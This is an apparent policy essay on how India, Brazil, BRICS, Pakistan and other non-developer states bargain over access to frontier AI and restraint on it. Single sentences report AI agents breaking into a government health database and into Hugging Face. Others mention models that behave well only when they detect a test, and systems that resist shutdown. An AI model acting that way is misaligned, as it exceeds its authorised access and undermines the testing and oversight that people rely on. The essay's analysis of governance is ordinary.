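Governments have had plenty of chances to see the risk. The Center on International Cooperation recounts that, on the day of the Security Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health statistics database. But in a United Nations transcript, a speaker warns that 118 countries, mainly in the Global South, have no meaningful part in the main discussions of AI governance. The speaker adds that countries and companies with the most computing power have more influence over which risks are measured. A health ministry in a small country may learn of a dangerous AI ability only if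 a foreign laboratory chooses to publish it. The LessWrong drafters largely assume the danger is real. In the discussion of their plan, one of them acknowledged that the plan depends on convincing middle powers that superintelligence could destroy them or leave the United States and China permanently in charge.

A government can recognize a risk without making it a priority. The drafters defend the step from one to the other with the Vassal's Wager, an argument about interests that gives governments a reason to care but is no evidence that they do. Canada's record is mixed. Solomon cited $150 million for Yoshua Bengio's work on safer AI as proof of a leading role, and that is substantial spending on the problem. But when asked about leadership on the board itself, he turned to domestic legislation, including rules for chatbots, according to The Canadian Press' *AI minister says Canada working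 ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety* (2026). Euronews' *Carney warns lack of global governance on AI an ‘enormous risk’* (2026) reports that when Carney called the lack of global governance "an enormous risk", he listed dangers to the economy, biosecurity, democracy and human dignity. Of these, only biosecurity comes close to catastrophe risk.

The drafters have worked out the agreement step in the most detail, with thresholds and joint penalties, but diplomacy has so far produced something looser. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, told Zeff and colleagues that when he texted Carney about a plan to regulate AI, Carney replied within ten minutes: "Of course. We're in." Joining an embargo would be harder than agreeing by text. Britain may get the next chance to turn goodwill into commitments, because it plans to make AI central to its G20 presidency in 2027. Chatham House's *Can the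 UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) urges Britain to lead cooperation among middle powers, which the think tank believes increasingly recognise the need to work together.

The draft also argues that a coalition would have something to withhold, and this claim is fairly well supported. Developers would miss Taiwan's foundries, South Korea's memory and the Dutch chipmaking machines. But the draft's entry threshold measures output and population, not chips. The European Union and India would together meet it with the Dutch machines but without the foundries or the memory, and a developer might run for some time on the chips it already had. Newman (2026), in *The table Carney wants a seat at?*, objects that private firms, not states, are writing the rules of the AI era. The June licence order counts against this, since one instruction from Washington made Anthropic switch off its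 best models. But that instruction came from the company's own government, and a foreign coalition lacks that kind of power.

The plan is weakest on retaliation. It assumes that members will withstand retaliation together, but the United States could deal with them one at a time, exempting one from tariffs and questioning another's defence guarantee. When a commenter raised this, one of the drafters conceded that the first version had not dealt with it and suggested very heavy penalties for members who defect. Such penalties might hold an existing coalition together, but they would also make governments more hesitant to join. The drafters also warn that a superpower that believes superintelligence is within reach may accept even complete isolation for a while in the hope of total victory. The coalition's remaining option would then be to use force and claim self-defence, and it is hard to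 imagine Canada or Norway attacking an American data centre.

All five conditions must hold for a coalition to force a determined developer to stop. Even if each had a 70 percent chance of being met given the ones before it, the chance of meeting all five would be only 17 percent. A developer that already has doubts might need far less pressure. People inside the industry have called for a slower pace, and the United States and China have reached a narrow deal on AI incidents. Outside pressure could help officials and executives who already want to slow down, though it would be hard to tell how much the pressure had contributed.

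### Rich allies and the wider majority

The most serious objection to this view is that it is presented as a claim about the world's majority but mostly describes rich allies of the United States. The *Journal* calls the leaders behind the push a club of Western presidents and prime ministers. *Middle Powers in the New Technology Order* (Tapscott, 2026) discusses a charter that Canadian foreign-policy experts want Canada and the European Union to adopt to unite "these democracies" in defending their independence. If only such countries acted, the prediction would hold for perhaps forty governments but not the other 150.

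Supporters can answer that somebody has to go first, and that rich countries are best able to. States elsewhere have also contributed to safety work. At a panel summarised in Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*, Eileen Donahoe cited the International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities, as examples of what middle powers and "global majority states" can do without controlling frontier AI. However, both are ways of sharing knowledge that don't withhold anything from a developer.

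The LessWrong draft agreement would enter into force only once its members had 20 percent of the world's people and 20 percent of its output. The European Union, Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea together meet the output requirement but have only about 9 percent of the world's people. To reach 20 percent, they would need India or a group as large as Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil combined. India and those four countries could not bring the agreement into force alone either, because they have about 30 percent of the world's people but less than a tenth of its output at market exchange rates.

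The wider majority, combining US allies with poorer states, would also be harder to punish than either group alone. The allies with the most valuable things to withhold, such as South Korea and Japan, depend on the United States for their defence, and Canada sells most of its exports there. Some poorer states are less exposed to US pressure but have less that a developer needs. But the coalition would have to win over sceptical governments such as Nigeria's and wary ones such as Pakistan's.

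## The view that access is the price of restraint

A coalition could try to win over governments like these by offering them something in return. This is the basis for a third view of non-developer states, which holds that they will accept limits on frontier AI, and may even help enforce them, if someone assures them a share of the benefits and a say in the rules. On this view, a state can negotiate how much restraint it will accept for a given amount of access, rather than having to choose between the two.

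### Pakistan and the call for a slower pace

In September 2026 Dario Amodei asked AI developers to "pace the frontier", or slow development until safety work and independent oversight could catch up. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*, reports that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the idea but did not help work out the details.

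Pakistan's foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, answered this call at the Security Council by warning that pacing "must not become a new form of gatekeeping". In the same speech he said that humans must keep control over the speed and nature of AI's future abilities, according to Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026). He argued that if a few set the pace while restrictions held everyone else back, existing divides would widen and a safety agenda could become a way to exclude countries from the technology. Because everyone would bear the risks of uncontrolled AI, he said, decisions about them "cannot rest with a handful of companies or capitals". Dar was objecting to limits that a few impose, which leaves room for limits that Pakistan helps to write.

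A year before Amodei's proposal, Pakistan's defence minister told the Council that AI must not become "a tool of coercion, or technological monopoly", as Dawn's *Pakistan calls for AI to be regulated under UN charter* records. That makes it less likely that Pakistan is simply following China, as a sceptic might suspect. Pakistan is a founding member of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, which China launched in Shanghai in July, and China has called the pacing idea a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* (2026). Pakistan returned to the Council in November 2026 to ask for guardrails against an AI arms race and for strict human control over nuclear decisions, according to Geo News' *At UNSC, Pakistan seeks AI guardrails to curb arms race* (2026). But those are limits on military uses of AI, which a developer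 could accept without slowing down.

Most other governments at the September meeting argued for or against limits without raising Dar's worry about exclusion. A Chinese state news report, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), gives their positions. France wanted AI's abilities to grow no faster than people's ability to understand, assess and control the risks. Britain argued that countries can enjoy AI's huge benefits only if AI is regulated. Michael Kratsios, speaking for the United States, said that rapid progress was no reason to pause, while Russia wanted each state to decide its own controls. China's ambassador gave development and security equal weight. But Gao Wen, who advises the Chinese government on AI, said at a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December that "development is paramount," according to *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026).

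*Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (CNA, 2026) quotes analysts in India as saying that the country is not yet pushing the frontier, so wider adoption is its more immediate concern. A government with that priority might not mind a slowdown in frontier development abroad, as long as Indian hospitals and farms could still get AI.

### How linkage works

Negotiating access and restraint together can produce an agreement where separate talks would fail, because each side can give up something it values less than what it gets. Suppose a developer state is willing to make its companies slow down but fears that they will move their training to data centres abroad. A non-developer state with spare electricity could back the limits by refusing to host any training that breaks them. It would lose investment worth 4 units and gain 1 unit from the lower risk of catastrophe, leaving it 3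 units worse off. The developer state would gain 5 units because its limits would now hold. If it also gave the non-developer state access to chips, models and training, which is worth 4 units to the recipient and would leave the developer state 2 units worse off, both states would gain overall.

| Outcome | Non-developer state | Developer state |
|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 0 | 0 |
| Access only | +4 | −2 |
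| Backing for limits only | −3 | +5 |
| Both | +1 | +3 |

The developer state won't grant access, and the non-developer state won't accept limits, unless they negotiate the two issues together. Both gain when each makes its concession depend on the other's.

Either side could still cheat. The non-developer state would gain most by taking the chips and hosting the forbidden training anyway, which would give it 4 instead of 1. One remedy is to deliver access in yearly instalments and end the exchange permanently if anyone cheats. The non-developer state then chooses between 1 unit a year and 4 units once, so it should keep its word only if the exchange has at least a 75 percent chance of surviving each year. The developer state chooses between 3 units a year and 5 units once, so it needs a chance of at least 40 percent.

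The American licence order of June 2026 proved that Washington can cut off access overnight, which makes cheating easy to punish. But it also cut off foreign users who had done nothing wrong, and a government that expects this to happen again has little reason to keep its side of a bargain. Giving states a say in when a supplier may cut off access could help, because they would then have more reason to trust the promise of access. The developers at least speak as if they would agree to this. Altman told the Council that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone", according to BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026).

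The example fails if the developer state does not want limits. Foreign backing for limits is then worth nothing to it, so the exchange leaves it with −2 and it refuses. The United States is roughly in this position, whatever the heads of its AI companies say. A rich non-developer state such as Norway might instead fund computing and training for poorer countries that back limits. This could bring more of the world's population into a coalition, but the coalition would still have to get the developer states to accept limits.

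Competition between suppliers also weakens a condition on access. If China already provides models that give the non-developer state 2 of its 4 units, American access adds only 2, which is less than the 3 the state would lose by backing the limits. The condition therefore works best when both developer states impose it.

### What governments have offered

The simplest arrangement is unconditional access, in which the supplier does not ask for restraint in return. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, made such a proposal at the UN in September, suggesting a Global AI Hub so that no country would miss out on AI's fundamental benefits (Jahangir and Hendrix). Schoemaker (2026) reports in *UN's Global Digital Compact Review Could Sideline the Global South* that China's new organisation, which has 29 founding members, also promotes cooperation and does not make rules. Unconditional access may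 be generous, but it leaves the supplier with nothing to offer in exchange for restraint. A recipient that already has its 4 units would drop to 1 if it supported limits.

A supplier could instead give access only to states that back restraint, for example by selling advanced chips only to countries that refuse to host untested training. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty contains a similar bargain, in which states that give up nuclear weapons keep a right to civilian nuclear technology. No government appears to have publicly offered such terms for frontier AI.

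Washington does favour some customers, but for reasons other than restraint. ANI's *India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability* (2026) reports that India asked for protection against abrupt interruptions after the June cut-off, and that the United States assured it "trusted partners" would have consistent access. *US assures India over AI ‘kill switch’* (Seth, 2026) reports the pledge alongside the growth of Pax Silica, an American-led group that coordinates AI supply chains to counter China. Being a trusted partner seems to depend on siding with America against China. Schoemaker thinks such clubs can work for states with something to trade. The others receive computing power and standards on terms they cannot set, which he calls "dependency with better access".

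A non-developer state can also reverse the condition and promise to back restraint only if it first gets access. The supplier then has to deliver first and trust the state to keep its promise. Dar came closest to such an offer, but he did not say how much access would satisfy Pakistan or what Pakistan would do in return. He could have promised, for instance, to bar untested models from the Pakistani market once developers guaranteed a supply of tested ones.

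A column in the Indian newspaper *The Pioneer*, *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not* (MK, 2026), urges India to argue for a temporary, verifiable pause. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies, and governments would agree in advance which AI abilities should trigger more tests or a halt. The column insists that the pause must not preserve the American and Chinese lead, and that countries without leading AI companies should have a say. This is advice to a government, and it doesn't specify what India would withhold if the companies refused.

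### Whether safety needs capacity

Some access demands may be necessary for restraint. Suppose a treaty prohibits the release of any model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon. To enforce it, a government has to examine the model before release, employ people who know how to test it, and run enough trials to catch a model that behaves well only because it has detected the test. A government that cannot do this has to trust the developer or the developer's own government. It also cannot tell a real safety rule from the gatekeeping that Dar fears, so it may reject both.

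Amodei seems to accept part of this argument. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), his proposals to the Council included evaluation and verification systems that states could use to assess frontier models. Many governments would need help well before they could use such systems. Schoemaker mentions delegations that lack the expertise to follow a technical process and governments that cannot afford to send anyone to the negotiations.

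The argument for access is strongest for dangers that nobody can see from the outside. Grok's images were visible, so Malaysia's regulator did not need a laboratory to find out what it was making. Testing a finished model takes far less computing than training one, so the argument supports asking for evaluators and early access to models, but not for a cluster of 100,000 chips. Several small states could share one testing institute.

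### Whether restraint drops out

But "capacity" can cover almost anything, from a team that tests for biological weapons to fibre cables and school lessons. Schoemaker reports that a representative of Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, said the next divide "will increasingly be about access to the capacity to shape technology". Negotiators who cannot agree on limits can usually agree on capacity, because recipients want it and suppliers often profit from it. In the example above, giving access left the developer state 2 units worse off, so it had a reason to insist on something in return. A government whose companies sell chips at a profit has less reason to insist, so talks that began over catastrophic risk could end with a training programme and a sales contract but no limits.

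Access might even make a state less willing to support restraint, as it does for the poor country in the extended version of Jones's model.

Supporters of linkage can answer that a carefully written bargain would avoid these problems. It could fund evaluators before data centres, release the money in instalments and stop if a recipient hosted prohibited training. It could also provide existing AI, so that the recipient's benefits did not depend on faster progress at the frontier. The UN's scientific panel lends this some support. In a brief summarised in Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026), it argues that countries can adapt open models or build narrower systems of their own while effective guardrails apply to frontier models. The panel published the brief a day before the Bridgetown summit on AI safety, where António Guterres called for talks on managing AI's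 risks, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

But if the panel is right, developers also have less to bargain with, because states can often use open models instead. The supporters' answer is most convincing for testing, because a state that can test models can enforce limits on them. When access means chips or cheap models, restraint depends entirely on the conditions attached, and governments have not yet proposed any.

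### Four questions that divide the three views

When a government has leverage, such as spare electricity or a large market, what it asks for in return is evidence of its priorities. A speech by a government with no leverage is weak evidence. A government that cares most about access will ask for chips and investment, while one that cares most about restraint will ask for limits on developers. A government that sees the two as linked will make one a condition of the other.

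Almost any government can sign a text that praises both safety and capacity. A signature is better evidence of commitment if signing meant giving up a contract, a supplier's goodwill or the freedom to host a data centre.

The views also differ on whether governments will keep ranking catastrophe risk low or could be led to rank it higher by better information and testing. If the low ranking won't change, governments will probably need something in return before they support limits.

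It is unclear whether linked bargains produce restraint or whether states gain access while the limits never take effect. No such bargain over frontier AI has been fully carried out, so the evidence has to come from other fields, such as Indonesia's refusal in 2007 to share bird-flu samples without a claim on the resulting vaccines.

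## What India has asked for

India has more to bargain with than most states without frontier AI. In February 2026 it hosted the AI Impact Summit, the fourth in a series of government meetings that began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023. The heads of leading AI companies travelled to New Delhi, where Anthropic announced that India had become its second-largest market (Nolan 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). India's requests while it had their attention are good evidence of its priorities.

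### The New Delhi Declaration

The summit's joint text, the New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact, has seven parts, which the hosts called pillars. In the wording published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), six of them mainly concern access.

| Pillar | What the endorsers favour | Kind of demand |
|---|---|---|
| Democratising AI resources | Cheaper AI resources and internet connections, so that all countries can develop and use AI | Access |
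| Economic growth and social good | Wide adoption, open-source applications and shared examples of successful use | Access |
| Secure and trusted AI | Robust systems, through voluntary industry measures, technical tools and "appropriate" policy | Protection |
| Science | More research infrastructure, pooled across countries | Access |
| Access for social empowerment | AI services that work across borders, and exchange of know-how | Access |
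| Human capital | Training for workers and officials, and better public understanding of AI | Access |
| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | Energy-efficient and affordable systems | Mostly access |

Energy efficiency affects how developers build, but it is not a restraint demand, because a developer could meet it while building something more dangerous. The endorsers also value it partly because affordable systems may reach more people. None of the pillars contains an inclusion demand, although India gained influence over the agenda by hosting.

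The words "risk" and "safety" do not appear in the Declaration. The endorsers call it important to understand AI's "potential security aspects", which could refer to AI-assisted weapons or to protecting a hospital's chatbot from hackers. They do not mention loss of human control or testing models before release. The word "voluntary" appears in all seven pillars. Even the access demands are weak, because the endorsers do not name a supplier, a sum of money or a deadline.

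The wording may understate what India wanted. The United States had refused to sign the statement from the previous summit, in Paris, and a text that both Washington and Beijing would endorse could contain little that either disliked. But there is no sign that leaders traded away a safety clause at the last minute. The draft that EU officials circulated on 10 February, the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), is nearly identical to the final version. That draft was already a revision, so an earlier one may have gone further.

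Nolan counted 88 countries and international organisations that had endorsed the Declaration when it came out on 21 February. The ministry's list has since grown to 92: 90 states, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Brookings gives 91 because it leaves out the United States. The list includes Russia and Ukraine, and Iran and Israel, but not Nigeria, Pakistan or South Africa. Governments this hostile to each other could all endorse the text because it committed them to very little.

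### The charter and the commons

The Declaration's endorsers also "take note of" a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, which they describe as a voluntary framework to promote access to basic AI resources, support local innovation and strengthen national AI industries. Kavita Bhatia and Anurag Deb, two officials working on India's national AI programme, explained the thinking behind it in an op-ed. According to the summary in The Statesman's *India AI Summit pushes 'democratic diffusion' of technology*, they argue that developing countries need computing power, data and ways to put AI to use to go from "AI takers" to "AI makers". This is a demand for access, but the charter does not oblige anyone who owns chips to share them.

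The Trusted AI Commons has more to do with safety. It is a shared collection of technical tools, benchmarks and good practice that any country can adapt. A government that cannot write its own tests might borrow some from the Commons, which would ease the shortage of evaluators that makes limits hard to enforce. But borrowed tests do not give a regulator access to an unreleased model or the power to stop its release.

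### What the companies promised

India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, also announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, two voluntary promises by AI companies. The signatories included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the Indian company Sarvam, according to DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026). They promised to publish anonymised data on how people use their systems, so that governments can study the effects on jobs and productivity. They also promised to strengthen testing in languages and cultural settings that developers have neglected, especially in the Global South.

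Neither promise commits the companies to test models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make a biological weapon, or to withhold a model that has them. But DGA Group takes the language promise to include safety testing, which could reveal, for example, that a model refuses to explain in English how to grow a pathogen but explains it in Marathi. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) calls the language promise the first of its kind and credits years of research and advocacy. By making this promise, developers accepted a demand for protection, which is more than most governments have obtained.

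EnterpriseAM put the investment pledges from the same summit at $250 billion for infrastructure and another $20 billion for advanced technology. Vaishnaw expected more than $200 billion for AI and other advanced technology within two years. The two largest pledges Nolan lists came from the Indian conglomerates Reliance, which promised $110 billion over seven years, and Adani, which promised $100 billion by 2035. Spread evenly, these would bring in only about $50 billion in the first two years, so Vaishnaw was either counting on a great deal from others or including money due much later.

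The American companies' plans were smaller but gave the country some of what it wanted. Microsoft had committed $17.5 billion to India the year before. The chipmaker AMD and the Indian firm TCS planned up to 200 megawatts of AI capacity, enough for one cluster of 100,000 current chips. OpenAI agreed to be the first customer of TCS's data-centre business.

India also joined Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain group, during the summit. Brookings describes an American National Champions Initiative that would include partner countries' leading AI firms in American export packages. Neither the companies' pledges nor the initiative, as Brookings describes it, required India to support limits on frontier AI.

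### Whether the summit sidelined safety

Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute told Nolan that people in the corridors discussed risks from child safety to loss of control with more urgency than ever, but that these risks "didn't make it to the official outcome". Alanoca and Okolo (2026) argue in *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* that companies captured the event, and point out that civil society groups were shut out of the main discussions on the day the technology executives attended. They see a clear move away from governance and safety towards innovation and national champions.

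These complaints would need different remedies. Alanoca and Okolo are mostly concerned with who holds power over AI, while Brakel is mostly concerned with what AI might do. The organisers could have given campaigners a place on the main stage and still produced a Declaration that ignored loss of control.

Attendance at the summit offers one defence of India's emphasis on using AI. Alanoca and Okolo report 600,000 participants, compared with about 1,000 in Paris and 100 at Bletchley. Brookings puts the number at 300,000, which would still make the summit far larger than the other two. Most countries use AI without building it, so a summit open to them would naturally spend more time on use. Brookings also considers India's national strategy pragmatic because it concentrates on public services in the country's 22 languages instead of trying to make every component of AI at home.

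Kirti Vardhan Singh, a junior foreign minister, gave the official argument at a UN meeting in Geneva in July. He said that countries of the Global South must close their capacity gaps before they can take a meaningful part in governing AI, according to IANS's *India remains committed to shape safe AI future* (2026). This explains why access comes first, but not why the company promises left out dangerous capabilities, since adding a sentence about them would not have reduced anyone's access to chips or training.

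A better defence is that the summits' focus had shifted before India hosted one. Nidhi Singh's essay for Carnegie India, *For People, Planet, and Progress*, describes how Bletchley focused on existential risk and how Paris had broadened the agenda by 2025 to the public interest and access to infrastructure. The American vice president, J.D. Vance, dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" in Paris, a year before the New Delhi summit. Safety was still discussed in New Delhi, where Yoshua Bengio presented the International AI Safety Report and several groups held sessions on testing.

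Still, India chose what to ask of the companies, and it asked for usage data and language tests. The companies' promises are a better guide to what India wanted than the Declaration, which needed the signature of a government that rejects global rules. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about uncontrolled AI, hoped the promises would start a process leading to binding agreements.

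### The model that Anthropic held back

Arthur Mensch, head of the French developer Mistral, warned in New Delhi that every government and hospital needs access to "the turn-on and turn-off button" for its AI. Four months later, the American licence order cut off access to Anthropic's two best models. One of them, Mythos 5, was from a line that mattered particularly to India's cybersecurity officials.

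Mythos is very good at finding flaws in software. Attackers could misuse this skill, so Anthropic gives the model only to a small group of trusted organisations, as Free Press Journal's *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos* explains. Indian agencies and companies first obtained access through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's scheme for securing critical software, according to Rediff's *Indian Firms Gain Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI For Cybersecurity* (2026), published on 6 June, six days before the licence order.

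The order set off a debate about self-reliance. *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* (Stan, 2026) reports a proposal for a fund of $5 billion a year to build Indian AI. The government began work on computing infrastructure that it could control at home (Kumar, *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development*). But it also kept asking for the American model. On 25 June S. Krishnan, the IT ministry's most senior civil servant, was in Washington seeking assurances against further cut-offs. Two days later *US govt clears limited access to Anthropic Mythos 5 AI model* (IANS, 2026) reported that Washington had restored access for "certain trusted partners".

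In July Krishnan called access to Mythos and similar systems a key priority and said India was negotiating with the American authorities and the company, according to *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (IANS, 2026). CERT-In, the national cybersecurity agency, had set up a "war room" to search software for flaws using other models, which officials thought offered 60 to 70 percent of Mythos's capabilities. By early November the agency also had access to Mythos. Ministry sources said it would proceed slowly because "the cure should not be worse than the problem".

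India asked Anthropic for access to a model that the company had restricted on safety grounds. It wanted to be among the trusted users and did not ask Anthropic to release the model to everyone. India wanted the model for defense, since an agency that finds a flaw in a power company's software can have it repaired before an attacker uses it. Defense also gives India a reason to want the next model, because if attackers will soon have stronger systems, a defender who falls a generation behind is vulnerable.

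The Indian government announced an AI Safety Institute in January 2025, which works through universities and other research bodies. But the cybersecurity agency received Mythos. Officials seem to have seen the model mainly as a tool for defending Indian networks, and less as one whose dangers India should help assess.

### A right to build, and a law at home

At the UN in September, the external affairs minister, S. Jaishankar, defended "the right of each nation to shape its ecosystem" by developing its own models, in a passage quoted by Jahangir and Hendrix. He also promised to make AI part of India's partnerships with the Global South. A worldwide ban on training new models would violate that right, but a cap on only the largest training runs would not, at least for now, because India's national models are far smaller. Jaishankar could therefore support such a cap without giving up any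 current Indian project, though it would limit what India might build later.

Finland and Norway launched their Call for Control of Frontier AI Models in the same month, with the support of 22 leaders by the Norwegian government's count. Jaishankar does not mention the Call in his quoted remarks, and India's position on it is unclear. India co-signed a declaration on multilateralism and UN reform that week, but it is not specifically about AI.

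Indian diplomats do talk about risk. In *UNSC Open Debate on 'Artificial Intelligence and International Peace and Security'*, George (2025) recalled Prime Minister Narendra Modi's call for AI governance that would address risks and build trust. In a statement on funding AI capacity, the Permanent Mission of India to the UN proposed bringing "compute, data, skills, and safety" to every country. Safety appears there as something a country acquires, like chips or training, and a country can acquire a lot of it without any developer slowing down. The Trusted AI Commons and the request for Mythos fit the same idea.

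The government's position on domestic rules has changed faster. In December 2025 it told parliament that India did not yet need a single law on AI. On 8 October 2026 Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper on regulation within a month, naming deepfakes as a major concern, according to Prokerala's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026). Two weeks later he said that AI's risks had crossed a "threshold" that called for legislation, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law* (2026).

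On the same occasion, Vaishnaw urged the three or four leading AI countries to agree on principles for evaluating the technology, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026). This is the closest an Indian minister has come to demanding restraint. It would be such a demand if the principles included holding back models that fail evaluation, but Vaishnaw did not say whether they would.

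The consultation paper had still not appeared by 6 December, when the ministry cited developments in advanced AI models to explain the delay, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026). Officials had already shown some reluctance to regulate broadly. In November, ministry sources told reporters that regulators of critical industries could be "a little tight", but that strict rules from the ministry would affect everyone.

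### Applying the three steps

India has openly demanded cheaper AI resources, reliable supply, access to Mythos and better language testing, so all of these demands pass the first step. The second step is harder to judge. India gave Washington something it wanted by joining Pax Silica, but it joined in February, four months before it needed assurances about access, and the June order still applied to Indian users. By then India could have threatened to leave the group or to favour other suppliers, but there is no public sign that it did. Its work on alternatives may have strengthened its bargaining position in private, since a buyer who can do 60 to 70 percent of a job with other models needs the best one less.

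India's request may have determined which agency received Mythos and when, without changing Anthropic's policy. CERT-In got the model, but Indian organisations had already obtained access once before the order, and Washington had started readmitting trusted partners by late June. Of the promises made in New Delhi, the one on usage data probably required little new from Anthropic, which had been publishing data on how people use its models since 2025. The promise on language testing is more likely to have resulted from India's influence, though researchers had pressed for such testing long before the summit.

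India did not seek restraint in any of these negotiations. No single customer could make OpenAI stop training models, but India could have asked for a much smaller commitment, such as a promise not to sell new models in the country before testing whether they could help someone make biological weapons. OpenAI and Anthropic already run tests of this kind and were both expanding in India, so they would have had little reason to refuse. That India did not obtain even this suggests that catastrophe risk ranked low among its aims in February. The delayed consultation paper could show whether that has changed. A rule that kept untested models out of India would make access to Anthropic's second-largest market depend on safety testing.

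## What Brazil and the BRICS group have asked for

Brazil is further along than India in writing a general law on AI, and in 2024 its authorities twice used access to the Brazilian market to change how a foreign technology company behaved there. In 2025 it chaired BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, when the group's leaders issued a separate statement on governing AI. *Brics* (Peduzzi, 2026) lists eleven members: Brazil, Russia, India, China, South Africa, Saudi Arabia, Egypt, the United Arab Emirates, Ethiopia, Indonesia and Iran. Together they have 48.5 percent of the world's people and 39 percent of its economy. China is the only developer state among them. Because BRICS works by consensus, its leaders cannot jointly ask developers for anything China would refuse, so their statements are imperfect evidence of what the other ten members want.

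### The Rio statement

The leaders signed the statement in Rio de Janeiro on 6 July 2025. In *Artificial intelligence must not be a privilege for the few*, D'Auria reports that President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva told them AI must not become "a tool of manipulation in the hands of millionaires". D'Auria reported at the end of the summit that Malaysia, Bolivia and Cuba, which are partners of the group, also endorsed the statement.

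The BRICS leaders begin their published text with a demand for inclusion. They want the United Nations at the centre of AI governance, with a meaningful role for developing countries, and want to avoid fragmented efforts "at all costs". A coalition of middle powers, or Mark Carney's technology stability board, would probably count as fragmentation unless it answered to the UN. But the leaders accept "complementary roles" for regional bodies and groups that include companies and campaigners, which leaves some room for such projects.

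They also defend each country's right to regulate AI within its jurisdiction and to develop its own technology. Brazil could use this principle to justify fining an American company, and China could use it to reject a foreign limit on its laboratories.

The access demands are broader than India's at the February summit. The leaders say all countries have a right to "benefit from, develop, and use AI", and they call for cooperation on access to "critical components", which presumably include chips. They also want fewer obstacles to research finance, better access to data, and technical standards that do not shut out smaller companies and poorer countries. They mention technology transfer only in a passage on intellectual property, where they want to balance it against the rights of owners, and they do not ask any company to hand over a model.

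The leaders encourage open-source development and "resource-efficient, specialized, and open foundational models". Openness would let researchers in Brazil or Ethiopia inspect and adapt a system without its maker's permission. It would also make restraint harder, because a developer cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it. The leaders do not discuss whether some models might be too dangerous to release. China also has a commercial interest in this clause, because its companies publish many of the strongest open models.

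Much of the rest is about protection. The leaders want independent audits for discriminatory bias, fair payment for copyrighted work, defences against fake images and text, and safeguards for workers. They also worry that relying too heavily on AI may weaken people's thinking.

The leaders say little about severe risk. They promise to address "both immediate and long-term risks", but in line with national policies, and their examples of misuse are fraud, computer attacks, cybercrime and data manipulation. They also want humans to keep "ultimate authority and oversight". Taken literally, that would rule out a system that resists being switched off, but the leaders name no test for such a system and no consequence for its developer. The guidelines cover only civilian uses of AI.

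Near the end, the leaders call for a "prudent approach" to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most intellectual work as well as people can. They say researchers should develop it ethically and deploy it responsibly to speed up growth, especially in developing countries. They fear that a few actors will control AGI, deepening inequality and creating "new forms of technological dependence". Governments with that fear could be satisfied if more countries had AGI, whereas governments that feared nobody could control it would want fewer developers, or none.

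### The group under India's chair

In September 2025, before its year as BRICS chair, India led a meeting of the group's foreign ministers, who again asked for AI governance under the UN and for equitable access to AI resources, according to SAnews' *BRICS calls for inclusive global AI governance* (2025).

When the ministers met in New Delhi in May 2026, they disagreed about the war in Iran and could not issue a joint statement. India published the *Chair’s Statement and Outcome Document at BRICS Foreign Ministers’ Meeting* (2026) instead. Its single paragraph on AI governance resembles the New Delhi Declaration from India's AI summit and covers cooperation on accessible resources, energy efficiency, science and social good. The ministers mention safety and "mitigating potential risks", but leave out AGI and open models. They also commit to implementing the Rio statement, so it remains the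 group's most detailed position.

The leaders met in New Delhi in September, two months after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face and eleven days before the Security Council discussed frontier AI. On AI, Zhang (2026), in *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi*, reports only that they recognised its "immense opportunities" for growth and sustainable development. The ministers had used almost the same wording in May. The report comes from a Chinese state news agency, which might have had its own reasons to emphasise the opportunities. But the columnist in *The Pioneer* who urged India to argue for a pause also thought BRICS had missed the laboratories' warning.

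Inclusion remained a strong theme. The leaders asked for more developing-country representation throughout global decision-making and in the UN's own staff, according to the text El Ciudadano published as *BRICS New Delhi Declaration 2026 (Full version english)* (2026). Peduzzi identifies UN reform and the fight against inequality as the points of greatest interest to Brazil. In October, members of BRICS parliaments returned to the issue of access and backed equitable AI for the Global South, according to IANS's *BRICS meet backs agenda for sustainable growth, equitable access to AI* (2026).

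None of these texts contains a threat or an offer. The members could have promised to buy only from developers that shared technology, or to host only data centres whose owners accepted outside testing. Because China is a member, the second promise would have bound one of the two developer states as well as its customers.

### Lula's speeches and the AI bill

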